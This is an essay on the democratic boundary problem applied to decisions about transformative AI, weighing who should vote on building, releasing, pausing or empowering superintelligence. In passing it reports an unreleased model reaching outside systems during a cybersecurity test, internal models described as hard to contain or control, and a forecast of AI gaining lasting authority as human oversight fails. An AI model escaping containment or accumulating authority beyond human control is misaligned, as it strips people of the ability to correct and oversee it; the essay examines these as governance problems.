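# Who should decide about transformative AI? The democratic boundary problem

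## The problem, and the AI decisions it concerns

The democratic boundary problem is the question of who belongs to the *demos*, the group of people entitled to take part in a democratic decision. Political theorists have discussed it mostly in relation to borders, secession and immigration. Artificial intelligence raises it again because a few companies now decide whether to build systems that could change life for everyone alive and everyone born later, and almost none of those people have a vote in that decision.

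OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, made one such decision in August 2026, after an unreleased model had reached outside computer systems during an internal cybersecurity test. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards. The pause was probably wise. But the same managers could have let the run go ahead, and the people a badly controlled system might have harmed would have had no more say in that decision than in the pause. Those people can be glad of the pause without having authorized the managers, that is, without having given them the right to act on their behalf.

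The political theorists Archon Fung and Sean Gray begin *The All-Affected Principle* (2024) with a similar case from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulfur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some places get a milder climate and others get worse storms, and neither the state nor the federal government stops him. Fung and Gray then suppose that the United States is well governed and that its people, who on balance gain from the project, fully support it. The people harmed in other countries would still have no say. Powerful AI raises the same difficulty. A vote in the US Congress would move the decision from a boardroom to an elected body, but would still leave out most of the people it affects.

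Émile P. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, complains that AI companies talk of respecting democracy while they deploy extremely dangerous technologies without the consent of the people. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.) The complaint is incomplete because "the people" could mean US citizens, the product's users, anyone the technology might hurt, or everyone. Until we know which group is meant, we can't tell what would count as getting its consent.

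### The demos and the regress

The American political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected the question of who makes up the people. Gustaf Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* (2018), tests this claim against two well-known definitions. The economist Joseph Schumpeter defined the democratic method as an arrangement in which individuals win the power to decide by competing for the people's vote, but he didn't specify who the people are. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross considered a system more democratic the larger the share of "the people" that may vote, but he took for granted who the people are. For Arrhenius, a decision made by a democratic procedure, with the votes counted honestly, is still not democratic if the wrong group voted.

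His examples show that the difficulty is common. When Stockholm held a referendum on congestion charges, only residents of the city could vote, and many people thought that commuters from the suburbs should have had a vote too. The Good Friday Agreement on Northern Ireland went to referendums in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, while the citizens of Great Britain were represented only by their government. An old-style Unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have called both of those boundaries arbitrary. Both could be dedicated democrats who accepted that a referendum should settle the matter. In Northern Ireland, an estimated 96% of Catholics and 52% of Protestants supported the agreement.

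Voting on who gets to vote does not solve the problem, because someone must first decide who can take part in that vote, and putting that decision to a vote raises the same question again.

1. Some people want a vote on whether a company may build a superintelligence. The vote needs a list of voters, and they disagree about the list. One side wants only American citizens on it, the other wants every adult in the world.
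2. They agree to settle that by a vote as well. This second vote also needs a list of voters.
3. If only Americans vote on the list, foreigners can object that Americans have shut them out of the decision about shutting them out. If everyone votes, the Americans who deny that foreigners have any standing can object that the second vote has assumed what it was supposed to settle.
4. A third vote, on who takes part in the second, meets the same objections, and so does every vote after it.

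Letting each group vote on its own membership does not help either. American citizens and a worldwide assembly could each vote, on the same day, to become the sole electorate. At some point somebody has to choose the voters without holding a vote.

Frederick Whelan, whose 1983 article gave the problem its usual name, concluded that democracy is a method by which a group decides things, and so cannot settle who belongs to the group. He hoped that admitting this would temper democrats' larger claims. Dahl also thought that democratic ideas yield no definitive answer. Arrhenius finds both too pessimistic, since democracy can also be an ideal about who ought to have power, and an ideal can be applied without first holding a vote.

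In a paper in Paul Bowman's collection *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), the Oxford political philosopher David Miller describes two reactions among people who think the problem insoluble. The conservative reaction is to keep the states we have, because any new border would be as arbitrary as the old. The radical one is to treat every boundary as permanently open to challenge from the people it excludes. Miller accepts neither, because people have redrawn borders in ways that made democracy work better, and a demos whose membership is always in dispute can hardly make coherent decisions over time. Applied to AI, the conservative reaction would leave decisions with the companies and governments that now make them, which would need a better justification than the fact that they already do.

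A vote cannot be the first step in deciding who votes, because that vote would itself need an electorate. Some electorates are still better than others, and we can judge this without a prior vote. For example, an electorate that includes women is better than one that excludes them.

### Miller's three questions

Miller also argues that the boundary problem contains three questions, which theorists need to consider together. The first is who is entitled to take part in the decision, which he calls the constituency, and he says most of the literature has kept narrowly to this question. The second is where, and to whom, the decision applies, which is the domain. The third is which matters the body may decide at all, which is the scope. For example, Oxford City Council can decide about rubbish collection within the city but not about health services, and Miller sees nothing obviously undemocratic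 in this limit on its scope.

Ideally, a body of people decides matters that are properly theirs, for the area that they alone inhabit. When the people, the matters and the area do not match in this way, one can change any of the three.

In the paused training run, the constituency was a small number of people inside OpenAI. The domain was formally just the company's own staff and computers, although a failure could have had effects far beyond them. The scope was a single run. Giving outsiders a vote would widen the constituency, which is the remedy most of the literature discusses. Containing the system so well that its effects stay inside the company would instead shrink the domain. A law could also narrow the scope by stopping companies from deciding on certain training runs by themselves. So someone can object to OpenAI's power without having to support a world referendum.

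The example also shows that "to whom the decision applies" is ambiguous. A company's decision to train a model can be said to apply only to the employees who must follow it, or to everyone the model affects.

### Five decisions about transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the conditions of human life at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It need not be superintelligent, because a large enough number of cheap systems of ordinary ability might have that effect. No one has yet built a superintelligence. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Madison Mills (2026) reported in late November that the two companies' internal models did not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field, but that a mathematician at Anthropic had used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years.

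People who ask who should decide about AI may have any of five decisions in mind:

- to build a superintelligence, which in practice means to start or continue the training runs that lead to it;
- to release it to people outside the company, or else to keep it for internal use;
- to ban or pause such development, for one company or for all;
- to fix the values it acts on, meaning the aims it pursues and the limits it respects;
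- to give it lasting authority, so that it sets priorities or makes rules for people who cannot in practice take the power back.

The last of these is a case of lock-in, a state of affairs that later generations cannot in practice undo.

The five decisions differ in how many parties it takes to carry them out. One company with enough money and computers can build transformative AI alone, but a general pause works only if every capable developer keeps to it. The decisions also differ in how easily they can be reversed. A company can withdraw a product, at least if it still controls the model, while lasting authority is by definition hard to take back. Finally, they differ in whether they forbid anyone to do something, as a ban does and a decision to build does not. A person might therefore have a good claim to a say in one of the five and a weak claim in another.

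### Who takes them in late 2026

In *AGI and Democracy* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal write that "a few people at very few companies" decide whether to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as a system that can perform any cognitive function at least as well as the median human, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. They call it self-evidently undemocratic that companies are allowed to pursue such a technology on their own, and they deny that a board of directors can represent the societies it would transform.

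OpenAI's own rules show how few people make these decisions. In its September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The journalist Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) described the approval process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial site. The training team writes its argument that the run is safe. A colleague from another team writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to answer it. The file then goes to a group of senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the file, and auditors get enough access to check it. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when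 it published them.

This is a real check on recklessness, because any one of the reviewers can stop a run, and an unanswered priority alarm pauses it automatically. But the reviewers all work for OpenAI, and the public is informed only afterwards, when the company publishes what it has learned from a serious incident.

Companies also make the decisions about release, though the law has begun to affect them. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May (OpenAI 2026), explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI still based its management of the gravest risks on its own Preparedness Framework, which includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Voters in California and the EU therefore have some indirect influence over how OpenAI handles its models, but neither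 law gives any to voters in Nigeria or Indonesia, who may use the same models.

The question is sharper for models that companies do not release. More than two dozen sources who knew of the internal debates told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them, and whether to train new ones at all. Some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

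That last remark matters for the boundary problem because a decision not to release a model can affect as many people as a decision to release it. If the model is hard to contain, people outside the company bear some of the risk without whatever benefits a release would have brought them. The company meanwhile keeps a capability that nobody else has.

Every pause on record at OpenAI so far has been the company's own decision. OpenAI says that it paused both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models, and that this weakened its competitive position (AI Today, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). It argues for common rules because a firm that stops alone can lose ground to the others. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on development, with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts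 text, as the shared yardstick (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for building smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the laboratories would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each step up. AI Today points out that the proposal leaves open where the first threshold lies and how a laboratory would pass the check.

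In Miller's terms, the constituency for such an agreement is the laboratories. OpenAI also wants governments involved. In its policy plans, it promises to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to act quickly and to combine public rules with collective action among the laboratories. "Democratic" in that title seems to mean chiefly that public institutions oversee the companies. Dahl found that the question of which public such institutions should answer to had been neglected. The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but if they settled the matter between themselves, billions of people would be citizens of neither country.

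Nobody holds elections about a model's values either. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, OpenAI publishes a Model Spec for its own models, and each company decides the final text. The values also depend on less visible choices, such as which data a company filters out and which answers it rewards. AI companies have sometimes asked the public for its views, and Lazar and Pascal credit these exercises with noteworthy improvements. But they object that input differs from control, because whoever invites input also sets the agenda and decides where input is welcome. They also expect the public interest to conflict with investors' returns on matters such as the sourcing of training data. If a company consults a million people but remains free to ignore them, those people are not a demos, because a demos has the power to decide.

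The grant of lasting authority is the hardest of the five decisions to attribute to anyone. No government or company has announced one, and Altman and Brockman say that people must stay in control. But Lazar and Pascal expect it to happen gradually, without an announcement. If an AI governs better than people, then clubs, schools, workplaces and public agencies each have a reason to let it carry out their rules. Next they let it choose which tasks to pursue, and then let it set the priorities. Each body decides only for itself, but together they give AI a blanket authority that no electorate voted on. Lazar and Pascal add that human oversight will not reliably prevent this, because decades of experience with automation suggest that people who are supposed to step in at critical moments fail to do so.

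This forecast could be wrong at several points. Institutions might keep the last step for themselves, or voters might punish those that don't. Lazar and Pascal concede that some people would welcome efficient rule by machines. But if the forecast is even roughly right, it will be too late to ask who should vote on the fifth decision once the smaller decisions have added up to it.

### Two principles for choosing the voters

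Most attempts to define the constituency start from one of two principles. The all-affected principle is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, and the all-subjected principle is that everyone the decision binds or coerces should. Miller traces early wordings of both to Dahl.

The two principles lead to the same conclusion on many familiar questions. Under both, it is wrong for a parliament to make laws for women while denying them the vote. But they lead to different conclusions about OpenAI's training run. A failure could have affected people anywhere, and the philosopher Robert Goodin argues for a worldwide demos from facts of this kind. But the decision bound only the company's own staff.

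## Everyone affected should have a say

In 1970, Dahl stated the all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. He called it "very likely the best general principle of inclusion" that anyone would find. Fung and Gray note that he saw it behind slogans such as "No taxation without representation". The idea is much older than Dahl, since the Code of Justinian, a collection of Roman law, includes the maxim that what touches all alike needs the approval of all.

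Arrhenius supports the principle with an invented case and a real one. In the invented case, the US government wants to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere and expects the fallout to kill several people. It can test over the Nevada desert, where the fallout would reach only Americans, or next to the Mexican border, where the wind would carry it only to Mexicans. In a referendum, US citizens choose the border by a vast majority. Anyone who thinks that existing states are the right electorates has to call this decision democratically impeccable. But it is wrong because the voters shifted the deaths, which would occur at either site, onto people who had no vote.

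The Barsebäck nuclear plant in southern Sweden is a real case. The Swedish parliament controlled where it stood, how its operators maintained it and when it closed. All of Copenhagen lies within 40 kilometres of the plant, across the water. The Danes would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident, but they had hardly any democratic influence over these decisions.

The principle also gives a reason for leaving people out. Arrhenius writes that Icelanders should have no say in the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, though they might have a say about the teachers' hair spray if it destroyed the ozone layer. In *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, the Finnish philosopher Eerik Lagerspetz (2015) traces both inclusion and exclusion to the value of self-government. People should control their own fate, and they don't if outsiders decide it for them.

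The billionaire's sulfur gun in *Termination Shock* is a similar case on a larger scale. Fung and Gray write that under the all-affected principle, everyone in the world should have a say over it. In the novel, other countries send spies to Texas to protect their interests, and one sends soldiers in the name of "climate peacekeeping". A government that feared a foreign superintelligence project would have much the same options today, along with diplomacy.

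Dahl had governments in mind, but most contributors to Fung and Gray's collection also apply the principle to companies, charities and even individuals. Anyone applying it to AI has to include companies, since they make most of the decisions. The extension seems right. If people deserve a say because of what a decision does to them, it shouldn't matter much whether a government or a company made it.

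### Goodin's argument

Goodin showed in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that nobody can determine whom a decision affects in time to draw up a list of voters, even though this looks like a plain question of fact.

The natural reading is that the people a decision actually affects should make it. Lagerspetz tests this on a choice between two options, one affecting only A and the other only B. Suppose A and B are valleys, and a government has to put a noisy data centre in one of them. If it goes to A, only A's residents are affected, so only they should have voted. But they would have voted to put it in B, in which case only B's residents should have voted, and they would have chosen A. If both valleys vote together, the data centre still goes to one of them, and the residents of the other had no right to vote. So no electorate is the right one for the decision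 it would make, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are.

The solution is to include everyone whom at least one option would affect, compared with leaving things as they are, so people in both valleys get a vote.

But somebody also chose the options. They put these two valleys on the list, left out a third, and never proposed spending the money on a hospital instead. Setting the agenda affects people too, so the principle also applies to that decision and to any earlier decision about what to propose. Lagerspetz points out that a dollar or an hour spent on one purpose could always have gone to another, so everyone who might have benefited from it has a possible interest in where it went.

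Goodin accepted the conclusion. In principle, he wrote, almost every person alive should have a vote on "virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

Others take that sentence as a refutation. The political theorist Nancy Fraser turned to a different principle partly because of what she calls the butterfly effect, the idea that everything affects everyone. According to the political scientist Mathias Koenig-Archibugi (2016), in *How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics*, Goodin would concede only that one may count the people whom some option would *probably* affect and leave out those whom it merely might. The electorate would still be very large. Since a world vote on everything is impractical, Goodin also offered two approximations. One is a limited world government that hears appeals from people harmed by states in which they have no vote. Failing that, international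 law could oblige states to compensate them.

Lagerspetz agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, and uses it against the principle. People wanted a rule for drawing boundaries, but Goodin's ideal has no boundaries. In practice we have to leave some people out, and we can't use the principle to decide whom. If the whole world cannot vote on some matter, it doesn't follow that a nation should vote on it rather than a village, because the objections to a world vote may also apply to a national one.

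Arrhenius partly answers this by distinguishing an ideal from a method for taking decisions. Utilitarians want to maximize well-being, but they can rarely calculate it, so they keep promises and obey the law, and judge such rules by how well they serve the ideal. Democrats can judge electorates in the same way. Lagerspetz replies that well-being is at least supposed to lie on a single scale, whereas nobody has a measure of how close an electorate comes to including everyone it should. He is right about many comparisons, but some don't need a scale. Adding the Mexicans to the referendum on fallout would bring it closer to the ideal on any measure.

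Koenig-Archibugi has a better way of keeping electorates small, based on the fact that earlier decisions limit the options left for later ones. He follows policy on child labour from worldwide debate about the problem, through the choice of the International Labour Organization to lead on it, to the design of a project for India and the work in the villages of Uttar Pradesh. The people in charge had fewer options at each stage, and fewer options usually mean fewer people whom the choice could affect, so the villagers need not consult the world. The decisions furthest upstream still need a wide electorate, and building a superintelligence is about as far upstream as a decision can be, because the result could change what every later government is able to choose.

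### A city's chatbot and a superintelligence

In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (2020), the political theorists Kim Angell and Robert Huseby list three versions of the principle, which give a say to people whose interests are actually, probably or possibly affected. The choice of version matters a great deal for an ordinary decision about AI.

Suppose a city of half a million people is deciding whether to buy a chatbot that answers questions about permits and benefits. If actual effects determine who should vote and the city buys it, the residents who use it or pay for it and the clerks whose work it changed were entitled to vote. If the city turns it down, hardly anyone's situation changes, so hardly anyone was entitled to vote. Counting probable effects gives a steadier answer, which includes residents, clerks, some commuters who deal with the city's offices, and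 perhaps the staff of the firms that bid. Counting possible effects gives a list with no natural end, because the city could have given the money to a malaria charity abroad, and a flaw in the software could help criminals attack other cities.

Suppose the decision is whether to build a superintelligence. If the builders succeed, and the system changes work, medicine and war as much as many of them expect, it will affect nearly everyone alive. Nearly everyone is also among the people it could foreseeably affect, and among those it could possibly affect.

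| Who gets a say | The city's chatbot | A superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| People actually affected | Users, taxpayers and clerks if the city buys it; almost nobody if it doesn't | Nearly everyone alive if someone builds it; disputed if nobody does |
| People probably affected | Residents, clerks, some commuters and bidders | Nearly everyone alive, if a modest probability is enough |
| People possibly affected | Nearly everyone alive | Everyone alive |

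The disputed entry is the case where nobody builds the system. On a strictly causal view, nothing has then changed for anyone, so nobody was affected. Arrhenius avoids this result by comparing outcomes. On his account, a decision affects people in the relevant way if some of its possible outcomes would leave them better or worse off than other outcomes would. By that test, the decision not to build a superintelligence affects anyone the system would have cured or killed.

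The claim that the three versions nearly agree about superintelligence is an inference, and it rests on assumptions that could be false. One is that superintelligence would affect almost everyone. A superintelligence that escaped human control could harm people who have never used a computer, and so could a war fought with the help of one. But a superintelligence that its owners kept in a laboratory to design new alloys might change little for most people, and so might transformative AI that falls short of superintelligence and spreads slowly from rich countries to poor ones.

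Another assumption concerns how probable an effect must be. The chance that a project will change a given person's life is roughly the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the chance that its effects then reach that person. If, for illustration, these chances are 20% and 90%, the result is 18%. If "probably" means "more likely than not", 18% is too low, and the decision to build a superintelligence probably affects nobody outside the industry. That can't be what the principle's defenders want, because an 18% chance of losing one's livelihood or life is surely a good reason to want a say. So the threshold has to be lower when the possible effect is larger. Such a threshold would still exclude a farmer in Peru from the vote on the city's chatbot, which has a tiny chance of changing the farmer's life and would probably change it only slightly.

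The inference is also weaker for one company than for all of them together. If a rival would build the same system six months later, one company's decision to stop delays it by six months, which may or may not make much difference to most people. A decision by every capable developer to stop, or by governments to make them, could change far more. Goodin's point about agendas applies here. A company that considers only whether it or a rival will build the system has left out the option of a joint pause, and people outside the company have an interest in whether that option is considered.

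### The rejected suitors

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick imagines four men who all want to marry the same woman. Her decision will deeply affect all four, but none of them has a right to a say in it. If being affected by a decision were enough to give someone a vote on it, all four men would have a vote on whom she marries.

Goodin answers that the principle determines who should vote on matters we ought to settle by voting, and that whom to marry isn't one of them (*Proximity Principle, Adieu*, 2024, in Fung and Gray's edited collection). He argues that a separate principle of limited government keeps a private sphere out of the reach of any majority, and that enlarging the electorate doesn't enlarge what it may decide. This answer works for the suitors, but it leaves a gap that matters for AI. Goodin notes that some people would extend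 the protection of private life to certain associations as well as to individuals, and he takes no stand on whether they are right. An AI company could say that research with its own money on its own computers is private in this sense.

That defence is weak when the research is dangerous. A rejected suitor loses the hope of a marriage he had no right to, while a person killed by an out-of-control system loses a life that the company had no right to put at risk. Nozick's example is a stronger argument against people who want to make a company build AI. If a superintelligence would find the cure for a patient's disease, a company's decision to stop could affect that patient as badly as rejection affects any suitor, yet it is doubtful that patients should be able to vote to keep the engineers at work. A government ban is more like a town council forbidding the woman to marry a man she has accepted,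 and that man would have good reason to demand a say.

Joseph Carens (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Immigration*, agrees with Nozick that the woman has the right to choose whom to marry, but thinks the example makes her look freer than she was. When Nozick's book appeared, she could not legally have married another woman, and unmarried women faced severe restrictions of their own. Other people had already fixed her options. Someone choosing a chatbot is in a similar position. Nobody else should get a vote on which one a person uses at home, even if a spouse resents the hours spent with it. But a few companies decide which models are available, and that decision is far less private.

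### Which interests count

Some effects on a person plainly shouldn't give them a vote. Arrhenius observes that my neighbour's reading or sexual tastes may disgust me so much that my well-being suffers, yet I should still have no power over them. He therefore wants an index of the effects that matter for having a say, which might differ from any list of what makes a life go well. Mark Warren, in the same collection as Goodin, would count effects on people's essential interests in developing their abilities and in governing their own lives together with others. Food, schooling and security affect these interests, while failing to get a seat at a new film doesn't.

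These proposals are sensible, but each depends on a theory of interests that voters dispute. Someone has to choose the theory before the vote, and that choice in effect determines who can vote. Theorists disagree even about whether benefits count. Lagerspetz thinks it obvious that only harms can create a right to take part, whereas on Arrhenius's test people who stand to gain are affected too.

Much of this dispute does not need to be settled to determine who should have a say in the decision to build a superintelligence. Survival, health and the ability to earn a living appear on any plausible list of interests, and a superintelligence could affect all of them. Excluding people who would only gain doesn't help either, because nobody knows yet who they are.

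The same dispute arises over an AI system's values. Suppose a widely used model treats all religions as equally likely to be true, and a devout man objects. If he objects to what strangers hear from it in their own homes, he has what philosophers call a nosy preference, like the disgusted neighbour's. But he has a serious interest at stake if his children learn from the model because their school uses nothing else. Most real complaints about a model's values probably mix the two, and the principle gives no way to separate them.

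### A new electorate for every decision

Dahl saw that three people in one city might have the same interest in its schools but different interests in its zoning rules. Should two of them vote on one matter and not on the other? Taken literally, the principle requires either a new list of voters for each issue or communities whose decisions affect nobody outside them. Neither seems possible. Drawing up each list is also a decision that affects people, so the regress about who decides who votes starts again.

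Existing governments already go some way towards separate electorates. Dahl counted 1,467 distinct political bodies in the New York metropolitan region, and eleven layers of government over the citizens of Fridley, Minnesota. Goodin proposes adding one more layer. Local voters would still decide local matters, while a body above the existing states would have limited authority over matters that cross borders. Everyone affected by those matters would vote for its members. This electorate would be permanent, so nobody would have to assemble a new one for each decision.

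The objection is therefore weaker for superintelligence than for most subjects. If building it, banning it and giving it lasting authority would each affect nearly everyone alive, then the list of voters is roughly the same for all three decisions. For the thousands of smaller decisions about buying and deploying AI, a city or country can keep its existing electorate.

Goodin's argument for giving each person one vote, however, might not hold for a body for AI alone. He defends equal votes because a parliament decides many matters, some more important to me and others more important to you, so our stakes roughly balance overall. He admits that this may not be true of a special-purpose body such as a school board, where some people have more at stake in nearly every decision. An assembly that dealt only with AI would also be a special-purpose body, which is one reason some theorists would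 weight votes by stake.

Judging whom a training run will probably affect requires forecasts on which experts disagree widely, a difficulty that hardly arises for schools and zoning. If a company's own staff make the forecast, they also decide who gets a say over the company.

### Voting in other people's elections

A friend in Latin America once told Dahl, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in US elections because American politics was bound to affect his country profoundly. Dahl found this troubling and wondered whether there was some wisdom in it. Fung and Gray think the idea that seemed absurd to Dahl may be a merit of the principle.

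Lagerspetz sides with the sceptics. He grants that the US government's decisions may affect him, a Finn, more than his own government's do. He thinks this may oblige the US government to consider his interests, but it doesn't give him a right to take part in US politics. Americans' relation to those decisions is different because their government acts in their name, even on matters that don't affect them.

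Lagerspetz also worries about voters who have no stake in a decision. Suppose a decision affects a thousand people, but a million others vote on it as well. Goodin had argued that this does no harm, because people with nothing at stake will vote at random and their votes will cancel out, leaving the thousand to decide. Lagerspetz replies that real outsiders vote on prejudices, mistakes and nosy preferences. Goodin's argument is shaky even if outsiders do vote at random, because a million random votes seldom cancel out exactly. The typical gap between the two sides is about a thousand votes, as large as the whole affected group. If the thousand were unanimous, random outsiders would still outvote them about one time in six. If they were split 600 to 400, the outsiders would reverse their decision about 42% of the time.

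This is a good reason to keep the rest of the world out of the city's vote on its chatbot, but it hardly applies to a decision about superintelligence, which would affect almost everyone.

Dahl's friend can also ask for something narrower than a vote in US elections, which would give him a say on American schools and pensions too. Goodin points out that federal systems routinely let people vote on some matters and not others, so foreigners could have a vote only on the policies that systematically affect them. For AI, that would mean a vote on whether and how American companies may build superintelligence. In practice, no such separate vote exists. Americans, who are about 4% of the world's people, elect a president and a Congress who will deal with AI along with everything else. Supporters of the principle can reasonably call this a defect of the institutions rather than of the principle.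 Lagerspetz's point about acting in the citizens' name still holds for AI. It explains why Americans should have a vote, but it is less clear that it justifies excluding everyone else.

### A vote, a hearing or compensation

Some people who accept that being affected matters don't think it entitles someone to a vote. Laura Valentini argues against making the principle a foundation for democracy. Fung and Gray list weaker uses for the principle, including as a tripwire, meaning that when a decision harms people who have no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate. The remedy may be something other than a vote.

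Lagerspetz comes close to this position. He argues that people who are significantly affected by a decision normally have a right to be heard, which may mean a right to be informed and consulted, to complain, to appeal or to sue. Hospitals, universities and firms often give patients, students and customers such rights without giving them an equal share of power. He thinks a claim to equal power makes sense only within a modern state. On his view, one could agree that a superintelligence would affect everyone and still conclude that its builders need only give people a right to be heard.

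A hearing gives people little influence if the company may ignore it. Many of these weaker rights also take effect only after the decision, as do the appeals and compensation in Goodin's two approximations. Such remedies suit the city's chatbot. If it wrongly tells a woman that she has no claim to a benefit, she can appeal, and the city can correct the mistake and pay her what she lost. But no court could restore control over a superintelligence that people were unable to switch off, and compensation cannot help people who have died. For a decision of that kind, people must have their say beforehand and be able to stop it. A worldwide vote would meet that condition, as would a veto held by representatives whom the affected people had authorized.

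## Everyone subjected should have a say

Some theorists think the all-affected principle gives votes to the wrong people. They prefer the all-subjected principle, under which the people a decision binds or coerces should have a say in it. This principle draws on an idea of self-government familiar from Rousseau and Kant, that a people governs itself when those who make the rules are those who have to follow them. It also seems to give votes to fewer people. Swedes get a vote on Swedish taxes because they have to pay them, but a Norwegian shopkeeper who loses customers when Sweden cuts its taxes does not. States allocate votes in roughly this way today, which defenders count in the principle's favour.

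The philosopher Vuko Andrić derives the principle from the concept of democracy. He starts from the platitude that democracy is government of the people by the same people. A group governs itself only if the people who decide are exactly the people over whom they decide. A democratic decision also gives every member of the deciding group an equal right to take part. So a person should have that right exactly when he or she is subject to the decision. One voter among millions controls almost nothing, and Andrić accepts that a vote hardly makes an individual self-governing, but he says the group governs itself.

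The same steps would lead to the all-affected principle if deciding "over" people meant affecting them. Andrić therefore needs a reason to think it means binding them, and he looks for one in four decisions that matter to a neighbouring country. A state seems entitled to decide alone to subsidize its timber industry, even though its neighbour's economy depends on its metal, or to replace an old church with housing, even though the neighbours go there on pilgrimage. It doesn't seem entitled to wage war on the neighbour, or to build heavy industry where the wind will carry the pollution across the border. These last two cases seem to support the all-affected principle. But the war would still be wrong if the neighbours had a vote on it and were too few to win, so the lack of a vote can't be what makes it wrong.

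This argument also works against Arrhenius's case of the nuclear tests. Americans outnumber Mexicans by more than two to one, so a joint referendum might still have approved the tests that sent fallout to Mexico, and the vote would hardly have made them right. But Andrić has only shown that giving the victims a vote isn't enough. Excluding them may be a second wrong, and where the numbers are closer their votes would have protected them. His point still matters for superintelligence. If a company exposes people to a serious risk of death, a worldwide majority in favour doesn't obviously justify imposing the risk on those who voted against it.

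### Coercion and claims to authority

"Subjected" can mean two things. On one reading, people are subjected to a decision if it coerces them by threatening a penalty for disobeying. On the other, they are subjected to it if whoever made it claims authority over them and so presumes they have a duty to obey.

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argues that a state coerces foreigners when it controls its border, because it threatens to use force against those who cross without permission. He concludes that citizens and foreigners should decide together how the state controls its border, according to Akira Inoue's summary in *The Proper Scope of the All-Subjected Principle* (2024). Abizadeh includes foreigners who never go near the border, since the threat applies to them too. He calls the demos "unbounded", meaning that borders may be legitimate but need a democratic justification.

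*Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform* (2017) draws an awkward consequence from Abizadeh's reasoning. Many democrats think citizens should obey laws they dislike because everyone had an equal say in them. If a state coerces billions of foreigners at its border without giving them a say, its legal system would have denied people's equality on a vast scale and would lose its general claim to obedience, even from its own citizens.

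The political scientist Ludvig Beckman (2023), in *The Boundaries of Democracy*, prefers the second reading. He holds that people are subject to a rule-making body if it claims the right to regulate their conduct and enough people accept the claim. This covers much more than states. The International Chess Federation, a local scout club and a company all make rules they claim are binding, so each has a demos. On this account, outsiders whom a training run might harm have no claim to a say in it, because it doesn't subject them to any rules.

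The two readings sometimes pick out different people. American courts ordered the French bank BNP Paribas to pay billions of dollars for breaking US sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and it paid. Beckman denies that the bank was subject to American authority, because European institutions decide which laws bind a company in Europe. He thinks banks in this position have strong business reasons to give in, since they could lose access to the American market. On the coercion reading, the bank was plainly subject to the American rules. A European AI company would be in the same position if the US government threatened to cut off its chip supply as punishment for training a forbidden model.

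Neither reading holds in every case, and *Who Should Decide?* (2024) gives a counterexample to each. If a stranger insists on entering my apartment, the police may force him to leave even though he had no part in my decision to keep him out. A teacher claims authority over what goes into an exam, but her pupils don't need a vote on it. The first example matters more for AI, because supporters of a ban may say that stopping a dangerous project is like keeping out an intruder.

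### What it takes to be subject to a law

Defenders of the principle often assume that we know whom a law binds. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) look for the most credible account of what it means to be subject to a law, and find serious difficulties even in the best one.

A natural first answer is that you are subject to a law if you could be prosecuted for breaking it, however unlikely that is. Some laws, such as the law on how to make a valid will, give people powers instead of duties. For these, the test is whether the law would apply to you if you acted under it.

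The number of people this covers depends on how one reads the conditions in the law. In 1917 the United States required men aged 21 to 30 who lived in the country to register for conscription. There are three ways to read such a law:

- On a narrow reading, it places a duty on men of that age in the United States and on nobody else, so only they should have voted on it.
- On a wide reading, it places a conditional duty on everyone in the world: register, if you are a man of that age living in the United States. A grandmother in Peru complies without doing anything, and she should have had a vote.
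- On a mixed reading, the condition about the country is narrow and the conditions about age and sex are wide. Everyone in the United States is subject to the law, and nobody else is.

The mixed reading comes closest to matching existing electorates. But if that is the reason for choosing it, the match can't also be evidence for the principle.

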